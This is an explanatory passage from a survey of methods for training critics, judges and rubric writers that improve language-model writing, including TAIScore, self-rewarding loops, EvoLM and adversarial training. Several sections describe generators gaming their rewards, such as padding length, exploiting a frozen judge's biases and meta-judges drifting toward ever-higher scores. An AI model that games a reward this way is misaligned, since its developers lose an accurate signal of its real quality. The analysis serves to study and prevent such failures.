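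Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better, but the revisions improved by only an extra 0.02 to 0.15 points across all five comparisons of critics. A large effect was unlikely, because the critiques' own ratings rose by at most 0.33. With a larger reviser, the extra improvement was 0.31 to 0.56, though some of that probably has nothing to do with the critique, because a larger model also rewrites better without advice. The closer match between critique and revision is more direct evidence for the argument.

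One task was to write a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shaped the characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival, strengthening the mentor's role and showing how the hero's journey affected society. The 8B generator made most of these changes, and the judge scored it 8.75 for following the critique. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher than the 8B critic's, 9.00 to 8.33, but the generator adopted only a few symbols and one subtler exchange of dialogue, and scored 3.50 for following it. Kim and colleagues chose this case because it fits their explanation, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

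Stronger models also fail to use all of the feedback they receive. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, a model that could see the correct answer gave feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the level they would have reached by using all of the feedback.

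The generator that follows advice best may not gain the most from it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers and asked two models to repair them. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A critique helps most when the generator can carry it out but would not have found the problem alone, and both conditions change as the generator learns.

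### TAIScore

Kim and colleagues designed a reward for this kind of critique, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAIScore. The judge reads the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision together, and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- *Critique quality*: whether the critique is true of the draft, specific, important and possible to act on.
- *Uptake*: whether the revision follows the critique.
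- *Targeted gain*: whether the revision improves on the draft in the respect that the critique raised.
- *Prompt faithfulness*: whether the critique and the revision both still fit the original request.

The judge then gives a final score, also from 1 to 10, and only this score is the critic's reward. It is not calculated from the diagnostic scores by a formula. The judge writes the diagnostic scores first, in the same response, so that it considers each question before deciding on the final score. The judge is instructed to give a low score when the critique is vague or when the revision is better for reasons unrelated to the critique, and not to reward unnecessary length.

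### One round of training

Each round starts by training the critic. The generator writes a draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the generator revises the original draft separately using each critique. Suppose the request is again for the opening of a ghost story set in a lighthouse, and the draft reads: "The ghost was in the lamp room, and the keeper was very frightened." The scores in this example are invented.

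| Critique | Revision | TAIScore | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the keeper's fear through something he does | He counts the stairs twice and gets two different numbers | 8 | +1.60 |
| Make the atmosphere more vivid | Adds "dark" and "eerie" | 4 | −0.53 |
| Join the lamp, the tide and a drowned brother in one image, and reverse it in the last line | Mentions a brother and changes nothing else | 5 | 0 |
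| Say which country the lighthouse is in | Names no country, but has a better last line | 3 | −1.07 |

GRPO makes the first critique more probable and the second and fourth less probable. The third might be the best advice for a stronger writer, but this generator couldn't use it. A reward that depended only on the revision would also favour the fourth critique, since its revision is better than the draft. All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same generator, so differences in the reward come mainly from the critiques and partly from chance in how each revision turns out.

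The next step trains the generator. The updated critic writes one critique for each of 3,000 prompts, and the generator revises its drafts. The judge then compares each revision with its draft, in random order and without seeing the critique. A program picks 2,000 at random from the revisions the judge prefers and pairs each with its draft for DPO. The critique isn't part of the pair, so the generator learns to write something closer to the revision directly from the prompt, and the finished model needs no critic.

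This last step matters because a model can get better at revising without writing better first drafts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an untrained 235-billion-parameter critic and Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. In one of its methods, the generator learns to produce its revisions from the original prompt alone. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first drafts. If the drafts average 5 and every revision scores 8, each revision gets +3. Comparing the revisions only with one another would give them all zero. Training on a DPO pair of revision and draft also avoids this problem, because it compares the revision with the draft.

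Song and colleagues raised the generator's score for first drafts from 4.20 to 8.80 out of 10 on LitBench, a story-writing test. GRPO without critiques reached 6.83, and ordinary reinforcement learning on both drafts and revisions, with the same critic, reached 6.41. Models graded the drafts, so the size of the gain for human readers is uncertain, but the results suggest that an untrained critic can be very useful if the generator has a good way to learn from it.

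### What the trained critic added

Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic. In their full method, co-evolution, they trained the critic and generator alternately for three rounds, using 2,000 prompts for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the generator in each round. The other methods used the same totals in a single stage. One rewarded the critic only for a better revision, and another only for the quality of the critique. The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100, first for revisions made with each critic's advice and then for the generator's unaided writing after DPO.

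| Source of the critiques | Revisions before DPO | Unaided writing after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | – | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore with co-evolution | – | 76.72 |

Most of the improvement didn't require a trained critic. DPO with the untrained critic raised the score by 3.08 points. Replacing that critic with an 8B model about a fifteenth of its size, trained on TAIScore, added 0.55, and co-evolution added another 0.76. The TAIScore critic's lead over the untrained one was larger before DPO, at 1.29 points. Pair selection probably explains part of why the lead shrank, because it discards failed revisions whichever critic caused them.

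The reported spread of about 0.1 points around each score comes from sampling three sets of texts from one trained model. Scores might vary more between training runs, so the 0.33-point lead over the critic rewarded for better revisions is weak evidence by itself. On HelloBench's tests of long creative texts, the same comparison gave 53.78 against 45.14, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

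A control experiment shows that the content of the critiques matters. Before any DPO, Kim and colleagues asked the original generator to revise its drafts with different kinds of feedback. The score rose by 0.97 points with no critique and by 1.01 with a generic request for clarity, relevance and overall quality. It rose by 2.78 with the TAIScore critic's critiques, but by only 0.55 when the researchers shuffled them so that every draft received one meant for another draft. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would therefore have come from a second attempt alone, and the rest depended on advice about the particular draft. The untrained 120B critic raised the score by 1.49, only about half a point more than the generic request.

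### Matching the critic to the generator

If a critique's value depends on the generator, a critic should work best with the generator it trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the Qwen3-8B critic, each with a different generator, then used each copy to train Qwen3-8B. The generator scored 74.62 with the critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with the one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 75.96 with the one trained with Qwen3-8B. The two mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic.

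The order of the results fits the argument, but it also follows the size of the practice generators, so a critic may simply learn more from a stronger generator. Training another copy with a 32B generator would help separate these explanations. If matching matters, that copy should do worse with Qwen3-8B than the matched critic. Results from programming also suggest that matching isn't essential. The CTRL critic had practised only with its own base model, yet Xie and colleagues found that one round of its advice raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 20.97%.

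Co-evolution is meant to keep the critic matched to the generator as the generator improves. It also refreshes the drafts each round, whereas the single-stage methods take all their pairs from the original generator. Fresh drafts alone can make a large difference. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO and a fixed reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the model scored 53.2% when all the pairs came from the original model and 81.6% when they came from a copy refreshed every ten updates.

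Kim and colleagues refresh the drafts far less often than that, in only three rounds, so the effect should be smaller in their experiment. But co-evolution's advantage is only 0.76 points, and they report no run with fresh drafts and a critic that stops learning after the first round. The advantage may therefore come from the drafts, the critic or both.

### One judge for every step

The same model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the critiques, selected the DPO pairs and supplied the untrained critic for comparison. It stayed frozen through all three rounds, while some other projects train the rubric along with the generator. If this judge overrates a certain kind of ending, the critic can learn to recommend that ending and the generator can learn to write it, and nothing in the loop will correct them.

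To check the judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, score 800 revisions from 200 prompts using the judge's instructions. The two models agreed on a best candidate for 89.5% of the prompts, counting ties for first place as agreement if they shared at least one top candidate. Among pairs that neither model scored as a tie, they agreed on the better revision 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reward therefore doesn't just reflect one model's quirks, but two models can share an error, and the check involved no readers. Qwen3-8B wrote both the critiques and the revisions, apparently before training, so the check doesn't cover the texts that the judge's rewards later encouraged.

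The human evaluation is better evidence that the writing improved. Three university students whose main language is English compared responses to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided each case. They preferred the TAIScore-trained generator to the original one 42 times to 3, with 5 ties. The TAIScore-trained generator also beat the one trained with the untrained critic 35 to 7, with 7 ties. The co-evolved version beat the single-stage one 36 to 5, with 8 ties. These margins are much wider than the benchmark differences would suggest, and too wide to be explained by which prompts happened to be chosen. But three students are a narrow sample of readers, and professional editors might value different things.

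The selection of pairs also depends on whether the judge, which doesn't see the critique at this stage, notices that the revision repaired the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which a revision made with feedback had removed a planted error and a revision made without feedback had not. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% when Qwen3-8B wrote them. These were mostly technical answers, and the judge compared two revisions, not a revision and its draft. If judges of prose have the same weakness, the selection will favour general polish over the specific repairs that the critic has learned to recommend, and the generator will learn less from the critic's most useful advice.

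## Training the critic on the generator's own drafts

Kim and colleagues' loop took every verdict from an outside judge fifteen times the size of the generator. A developer may have no such judge, or may want the generator to keep improving after it matches the judge. Several methods therefore train the critic on the generator's own drafts. People may write or rank some texts before such a loop starts, but they add no new judgements while it runs.

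### One model that writes and judges

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to both write responses and grade them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 responses written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a fine-tuned copy of the model score responses that people had ranked, and kept the scores that matched the human ranking. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four responses and graded each three times on a five-point scale covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The updated model then wrote and graded the next batch.

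Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, ordering 81.7% of human-ranked pairs as people had, up from 78.7%, although the loop contained no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. They note that the model's responses became 2.3 times as long, which may explain part of the higher win rate, since graders tend to favour long answers. They expected the improvement to level off.

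*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding loop with Llama 3 8B. To limit response length, it chose the shortest of the top-scoring responses as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. The length-adjusted win rate over four rounds was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 percentage points.

The researchers blamed the judge, which the loop never trained directly, so they added a third role, the *meta-judge*, played by the same model. The meta-judge reads two gradings of one response and picks the more accurate one, and the two gradings then form a preference pair that trains the judge. With this addition, the win rate reached 39.4% after four rounds.

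The meta-judge soon became almost useless. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. A sound meta-judge would often choose the lower one. The judge also became more generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good response from a better one. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever grading came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last. Since one model filled all three roles, nothing in the loop counteracted its growing bias toward high scores.

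### Training the rubric and freezing the judge

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) freeze the judge and train the model that writes its rubrics. That model, Qwen3-8B, does two jobs under different prompts. As the generator, it writes responses. As the *rubric writer* (the paper's "rubric generator"), it turns each prompt into a short list of weighted criteria. The judge, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, reads the prompt, the rubric and one response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues reason that a small model can apply a concrete criterion that it could not have thought of.

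Training alternates between the generator and the rubric writer every 50 steps. In the generator's phase, the rubric writer supplies one rubric per prompt, the generator writes eight responses, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. In the rubric writer's phase, the model proposes a group of rubrics for one prompt. The judge applies each rubric to the same two responses, one of which is labelled "better", and GRPO favours the rubrics that give the better response the largest lead in score.

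Li and colleagues create those labels from the generator's own output in three ways. In the most important, *temporal contrast*, a program pairs a current response with one the generator wrote for the same prompt 20 to 100 steps earlier, and labels the current one as better. In the second, the generator reads one of its responses, guesses which question it answers, and answers the guessed question. The original response is labeled as better because it addressed the real prompt. In the third, a response written with the rubric in view is labeled as better than one written without it.

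The paper describes an equal mixture of the three methods as the default, but its main results come from a run with temporal contrast alone. That run averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for each of the other two methods alone and 67.8% for all three together.

### The rubric writer's reward

The mathematics treats a rubric as the hidden reason why one response is better than another. If J(r, y) is the judge's score for response y under rubric r, then

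P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | r) = σ(J(r, y⁺) − J(r, y⁻))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the judge's score under a written rubric in place of a hidden score. Nobody can search every possible rubric for the one that best explains a preference, so Li and colleagues train the rubric writer to propose likely ones. The training maximizes the probability of the labelled winners, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the rubrics the original model would write. Statisticians call this variational inference.

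In practice, Li and colleagues replace the logarithm of that probability with a simpler reward:

R = 0.7 × (J(r, y⁺) − J(r, y⁻)) + 0.3 × F

F is 1 if the rubric follows a fixed format that a program can parse, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the generator has written two openings for the lighthouse story. Using one rubric, the judge scores the later opening 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5. If the format is valid, the rubric gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. A second valid rubric, under which the openings tie, gets 0.30. A third valid rubric, under which the earlier opening scores 0.3 higher, gets 0.09. If these three rubrics form a group, GRPO makes the first more probable and the third less probable, and leaves the second unchanged.

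The rubric writer sees only the prompt, not the two responses, so it has to learn what the responses labelled better generally have in common for that kind of prompt. It can't earn reward by picking out a quirk of one draft, such as a misspelled name.

### What the trained rubrics measure

During training, the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters, and bare labels such as "Keyword Frequency" fell from 23.5% of criteria to 0.3%. For a test prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained rubric writer put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge can check that easily, but the reward is only as reliable as the rubric writer's arithmetic. The rubric writer's instructions had already recommended this strategy for questions with short answers, including the weight of 0.8, so it did not have to emerge from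 training.

Another prompt asked for a summary of AI's effect on software development. The summary had to have exactly three paragraphs with bracketed titles, use a keyword twice in each paragraph, and avoid two forbidden words. The untrained model's rubric gave half the weight to these constraints and half to audience, depth and flow. The trained model's rubric gave 80% to the constraints, 20% to the content and nothing to flow. In the rubric for an opinion article, "coherence and flow" had 20% of the weight early in training and was gone by the end.

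The reward explains the shift toward concrete checks. A criterion widens the gap between two scores only if the judge can apply it, and a very small judge can count keywords more reliably than it can assess flow. Li and colleagues attribute the method's strength to this shift, which is plausible for mathematics and code. In prose, the shift moves the reward away from qualities that a reader may care about most. They acknowledge that they know less about its effect on purely subjective criteria.

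### Results on twelve tests

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. The first column of figures below shows how well each critic picked the preferred response on RewardBench 2, a set of recorded preferences. Most of its questions offer four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. The other columns show the trained generator's scores. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Average of twelve tests | HumanEval+ (code) | AlpacaEval (open-ended) |
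|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| EvoLM's trained rubrics | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |

The reward model predicted recorded preferences far more accurately than the other critics, but it trained the worst generator. Writing-Zero reports a similar result for its reward model, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs seems to be a poor guide to how a generator will turn out after training against the critic for hundreds of steps. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization. They argue that a generator can learn to exploit a fixed scoring standard, whereas EvoLM's rubrics keep changing.

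The paper's table supports only part of that explanation. The untrained Qwen3-8B rubric writer was also fixed, yet the generator trained with it finished 7.8 points above the one trained with the reward model. Most of the 9.6-point gap therefore comes from using rubrics instead of this reward model. Training the rubric writer along with the generator accounts for at most the remaining 1.8 points. A version that trained the rubric writer first and the generator afterwards reached 68.3%, one point below the alternating version.

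The average is also a strange measure for a writing model, because eleven of the twelve tests cover mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge and instructions that a program can check. Only AlpacaEval tests open-ended responses, and its requests are mostly everyday questions, not stories or essays. On AlpacaEval, EvoLM's trained rubrics did more than three points worse than the rubrics from either untrained model. EvoLM's lead over those two methods in the average comes from the two coding tests. On the other ten tests, the three methods' averages are within 0.2 points of one another.

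### How much the rubrics mattered

Li and colleagues also varied the parts of the method one at a time and found that the generator's average score barely depended on the critic's quality. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 22.1% on RewardBench 2, no better than guessing, yet the generator trained with it averaged 67.9%. Judges with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were far more accurate, but the generators trained with them averaged 66.5%, 67.1%, 69.0% and 67.7%.

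Li and colleagues call the format term essential because, without it, the share of valid rubrics fell from more than 85% to as little as 23%. But the version with 23% valid rubrics, which rewarded each rubric only for ranking the pair correctly, trained a generator that scored 69.5%, the highest average in all the experiments.

Li and colleagues read these results as evidence that the method is robust. The results may instead mean that the twelve tests depend little on what the rubrics contain, and that differences of a point or two are mostly chance. The comparison doesn't include a score for Qwen3-8B before training, which would help to decide by showing how much any of these rewards added.

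### Is a later draft a better draft?

Temporal contrast assumes that the generator improves as it trains, so a draft's age can label its quality without annotation. If the generator drifts without improving, the labels still favor its later drafts, and training on them reinforces the drift.

Suppose the judge slightly overrates stories that end with a moral. The generator starts to add morals, so after 50 steps they are more common in its current stories than in its earlier ones. The program labels the current stories as better. The rubric writer can then widen the score gap between the two sets with a criterion such as "the ending states a clear lesson", which a small judge can easily check. Stories with morals score higher under the new rubrics, so the generator writes more of them.

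This process has a limit. Once every story from the past 100 steps ends with a moral, the criterion no longer separates later stories from earlier ones, and the rubric writer gains nothing by keeping it. But the generator gets no reward for dropping the habit either. The danger is real, since responses from Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled in length over two rounds. A rubric writer trained on those rounds with temporal contrast could have earned a high reward by including a criterion for thoroughness.

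Li and colleagues answer that the generator does improve, and that the gap of at least 20 steps makes the improvement large enough to detect. Their results give this some support. Temporal contrast produced a better generator than either of the other kinds of pair, including on AlpacaEval, where it scored 42.2% and the others scored 35.5% to 39.0%. The size of the gap made little difference, with an average of 68.6% for gaps of 5 to 20 steps and 68.9% for gaps of 100 to 300 steps.

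Li and colleagues also compared the trained rubrics with criteria from outside the training loop, which experts had written for HealthBench and ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. GPT-4.1 ranked responses using the experts' criteria, and the 1.7B judge ranked the same responses using generated rubrics. On HealthBench, the two rankings agreed on 58.4% of pairs when EvoLM wrote the rubrics and 52.5% when GPT-4.1 did. On ResearchQA, the figures were 59.3% and 51.0%. So the rubric writer had learned something that holds beyond its own generator's habits, although chance agreement would be 50% and both tests' criteria emphasize correct and complete information more than good prose.

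Li and colleagues also used EvoLM's finished rubric writer to train two other models. Average scores were again higher than with GPT-4.1's rubrics, by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On AlpacaEval, however, Qwen3-4B scored the same with either source of rubrics, and Llama scored lower with EvoLM's rubrics (18.4%) than with GPT-4.1's (22.6%).

Li and colleagues also tested whether using one model to write both the rubrics and the responses causes bias, since the model might write rubrics that its own responses happen to satisfy. With separate models, the rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0% to 48.4%, which they take as a sign of mild bias, but the generator's average stayed at 69.3%. Separate models would not remove the danger from temporal contrast, because the labels would still depend on the age of the drafts.

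None of these experiments measures how often the later draft is better. A cheap, direct test would be to show readers pairs of stories from different points in training, without dates, and count how often they prefer the later one. The assumption that later drafts are better is reasonable for mathematics and code, where a program can confirm that the generator is improving, but no one has yet shown that it holds for fiction. Some other methods avoid this assumption by using expert writing to set the critic's standard.

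### Checkable tasks as an anchor

A critic can also get its labels from tasks in which success doesn't depend on taste. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A model reads reports of failed and successful runs and proposes new criteria. A criterion is useful only if a judge applying it would reach different answers for the failures and the successes. If nearly every run triggers an existing criterion, the model tries to replace it with a sharper one. An agent that drifted into a bad habit would fail more often, and the next set of criteria could target the habit. Short stories have no such record of success or failure.

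Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained on both kinds of task. The model judges its own responses to open-ended requests, and those judgements supply a reward. Moonshot AI also updates the critic on tasks with checkable answers, so its training doesn't depend only on its own judgements. If the critic began to accept faulty proofs, this training would correct it. The correction may not carry over to prose, since a critic could become stricter about arithmetic and still overrate grand endings.

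The comparison in EvoLM offers a little evidence on that point. It includes RLCER, a 2026 method that trains rubrics and generator together but ties the rubrics to correct answers, and which was trained here only on mathematics problems. Li and colleagues report that its generator averaged 66.7% on the twelve tests and scored 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 45.9% on AlpacaEval for untrained rubrics. Its rubrics also became vaguer on the mixed set of prompts they examined, where the share of criteria that were bare labels rose from 15.3% to 28.1%. The result suggests that a critic won't learn to judge prose from mathematics alone, but it doesn't show what would happen in a system like Kimi K2, which trains on both kinds of task.

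### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

The most self-contained critic is the current model's own log-probability for a text, used directly as the reward without a written verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that uses this reward and updates the model with a variant of DPO. In the simplest case, each round squares the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. If a model chooses between two endings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, one round changes them to 69% and 31%, and the next to 84% and 16%. The loop therefore strengthens the model's existing preferences, which can help in mathematics, where a model's most probable answer is often the right one.

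In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a writing model on a curated set of texts, froze a copy, and used the copy's average log-probability per token as the reward for further training. The scores improved somewhat, but the writing became more predictable and repetitive, an effect they call triviality bias.

Rewarding the generator for average log-probability biases it toward the most expected phrase in every sentence, because the average is highest when the generator always chooses the most likely word. Suppose that three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A generator that picks them at those rates gets an average reward of −0.90 per word, while one that always picks the first gets −0.51.

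Their correction compares two frozen copies of the model, one from before the fine-tuning on curated texts and one from after it. If the earlier copy gives a word probability b and the later copy gives it probability s, the word's reward is

r = log s + 3 × (1 − s)² × log(s / b)

The last factor is positive for words that fine-tuning made more probable and negative for words it made less probable. The factor (1 − s)² removes the correction for words that are already almost certain.

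In a sentence that begins "The night was", if "dark" has a probability of 0.6 in both copies, the correction is zero and the reward is −0.51. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "loud" from 0.02 to 0.10, its reward is −2.30 + 3.91, or +1.61, which is higher than the reward for "dark" even though "loud" is less expected. A word whose probability fell from 0.10 to 0.02 gets −8.55. The correction therefore favours unexpected words that are typical of the curated texts, rather than unexpected words in general.

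Wang and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the model's scores on the literature and arts part of WritingBench, graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 54.0 |
| After fine-tuning on curated texts | 63.1 |
| Then trained on plain log-probability | 64.6 |
| Then trained on the corrected reward | 67.8 |

On DeepWriter-8B, a model that other researchers had already specialised for writing, the plain reward lowered the same score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected one raised it to 74.2. Both parts of the formula are necessary. Without the log-probability term, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell to 60.1, lower than after fine-tuning alone. Without the factor (1 − s)², it fell to 62.7.

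Wang and colleagues also asked three strong models to mark the best sentences in 10,000 texts. For each text, they compared the marked sentences with an equal number of the sentences each reward scored highest. The plain reward's top-scoring sentences included 20.7% of the marked ones, and the corrected reward's included 35.8%. Models did all the grading in these experiments, with no human readers.

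The method needs no judge during training, but it needs good example texts. Fine-tuning on them produced 9.1 of the 13.8 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained, and the difference between the two copies defines the correction. Wang and colleagues also add a curated text to each group of eight drafts, which raises the average that the drafts have to beat in GRPO. Because both copies stay frozen, the scoring standard can't drift with the generator as EvoLM's rubrics might, but it can't rise either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward drawn from a model's existing abilities has a ceiling.

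## Training the critic to recognise expert writing

EvoLM trained its rubric writer using the age of drafts as the label, on the assumption that later drafts are better. Expert writing can provide the label instead. A developer can take a passage by a good author, have the generator write its own version for the same place in the text, and train the critic to score the author's version higher. The generator then trains against that critic, and the critic trains on whatever differences remain. The expert texts already exist, so nobody has to collect new preferences.

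### Generative adversarial networks

The idea predates today's language models. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other, mainly to produce images. The discriminator receives real and generated examples and estimates the probability D that each one is real. The generator learns to raise D for its own output. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

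For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among real examples and q(x) is its probability among generated ones. An example that is three times as common in the real data gets 0.75, and the generator gains by producing it more often. The process settles when p and q are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere. The generator then reproduces the real data, weak examples included, and has no reason to improve on them.

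The generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. If the discriminator is much stronger, it rejects everything with near certainty, so a slight improvement in the generator's output adds almost nothing to its reward. A generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may produce the same few outputs over and over.

### Why the first text versions did poorly

An image consists of numbers, so an image generator can use the discriminator's feedback to shift each one slightly and make the image look more real. This doesn't work for text because a word can't be shifted slightly. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) instead used the discriminator's probability that a text was real as a reward for reinforcement learning. The discriminator could score only finished texts, so a program valued each word by completing the text from that point several times and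 averaging the scores. The generator first learned from real texts in the ordinary way, and then the two models took turns training. Yu and colleagues reported better results than ordinary training on poems, speeches and music.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that such results depended on tests that ignored variety. On one of SeqGAN's measures, a program that only repeated a single good sentence would get a perfect score. An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality if its user lowers the temperature, which makes it pick less probable words less often. On SeqGAN's artificial test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of three later adversarial systems scored 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4.

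Caccia and colleagues then compared the models at many temperatures. Ordinary training gave better quality at every level of variety, even though they had tried six times as many settings for their own adversarial model. That model's output also became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began.

*Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) identifies the main difficulty as getting useful feedback from the discriminator to the generator. The discriminator could separate good samples from bad ones almost perfectly, but its output didn't show which words were at fault. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) describe the related problem that, early in training, the discriminator easily recognises every generated sentence as fake, so the generator gets no signal. They gave the generator a reward after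 every word, used very large batches of text, and kept the discriminator from fitting its examples too closely. With these changes, the generator could learn without ordinary training first, but it only roughly matched an ordinarily trained model.

### Language models as discriminators

Pretrained language models ease both problems, because the generator starts out fluent and the critic can compare meaning as well as wording. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model in both roles. As the critic, the model reads an expert's answer and a generated one, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, the generator gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and each can get a partial reward for a tie.

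At first, the critic classified one answer at a time, but training became unstable. Once the generator comes close to the expert, a critic that sees a single answer can only guess, and the reward becomes noise. When the critic compared answers in pairs instead, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than other methods achieved.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) made single-text scoring work in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. A separate judge estimates the probability that a text comes from a reference collection, and the generator's only reward is that probability. The program skips updates to the judge whenever the judge's accuracy passes a threshold, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

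The researchers used this method to train a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant applications from the titles alone. Human scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. This is good evidence that the model's abstracts resemble real ones, but they could do so without being well written.

### Judges that prefer the model's version

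In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues first tested whether ordinary judges rank expert writing above a model's. They removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from well-written papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Each judge then compared every replacement with the original, in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

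The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. A standard rubric made the problem worse. GPT-5.6 wrote a prompt to generate a rubric for each section, and under those rubrics the model's version outscored the expert's every time. This may be partly because models are known to prefer text like their own. A generator trained on these scores would learn to write less like the experts.

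### Revising the prompt that writes the rubrics

The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), revises the prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric and leaves the judge's parameters unchanged. The model reads a paper with one section missing and writes four to six weighted criteria. It doesn't see the expert's section, so it can't simply list what that section contains.

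A judge scores each version from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average. The program also lowers the score of any version shorter than 88% or longer than 115% of the original, because models otherwise wrote sections two or three times too long and scored higher for it.

A prompt is better if its rubrics produce a larger gap between the experts' average score and the model's, with the experts ahead. After each trial, another model, the optimizer, receives the current instructions, the average gap and a list of examples with the worst failures first. Each example includes both scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's one-line reasons. The optimizer then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It has a limit of about 1,600 words, so it must merge criteria instead of adding more. It never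 receives the competing sections or any results from the papers set aside for validation.

The first experiment used four sections from each of 13 papers, with eight papers for revising the prompt and five for validation. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rival sections and the rubrics and judged the results, and Kimi K2.6 was the optimizer. On the validation papers, the gap started at −4.2 points, strongly in the model's favour. It turned positive at the fourth of seven revisions and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth.

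The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 during the run, and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Lower marks for the model therefore made up about three quarters of the change the optimizer produced, and the experts still received only half of the available points. The final averages are only 2.3 apart, so they probably don't come from the revision with the widest gap.

The peak is also the best of several attempts on only 20 sections, so it may be a little too high. But three other judges using the same rubrics found gaps of +1.65 to +2.15, so the result doesn't depend on Muse Spark's judging alone.

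### What the learned rubrics reward

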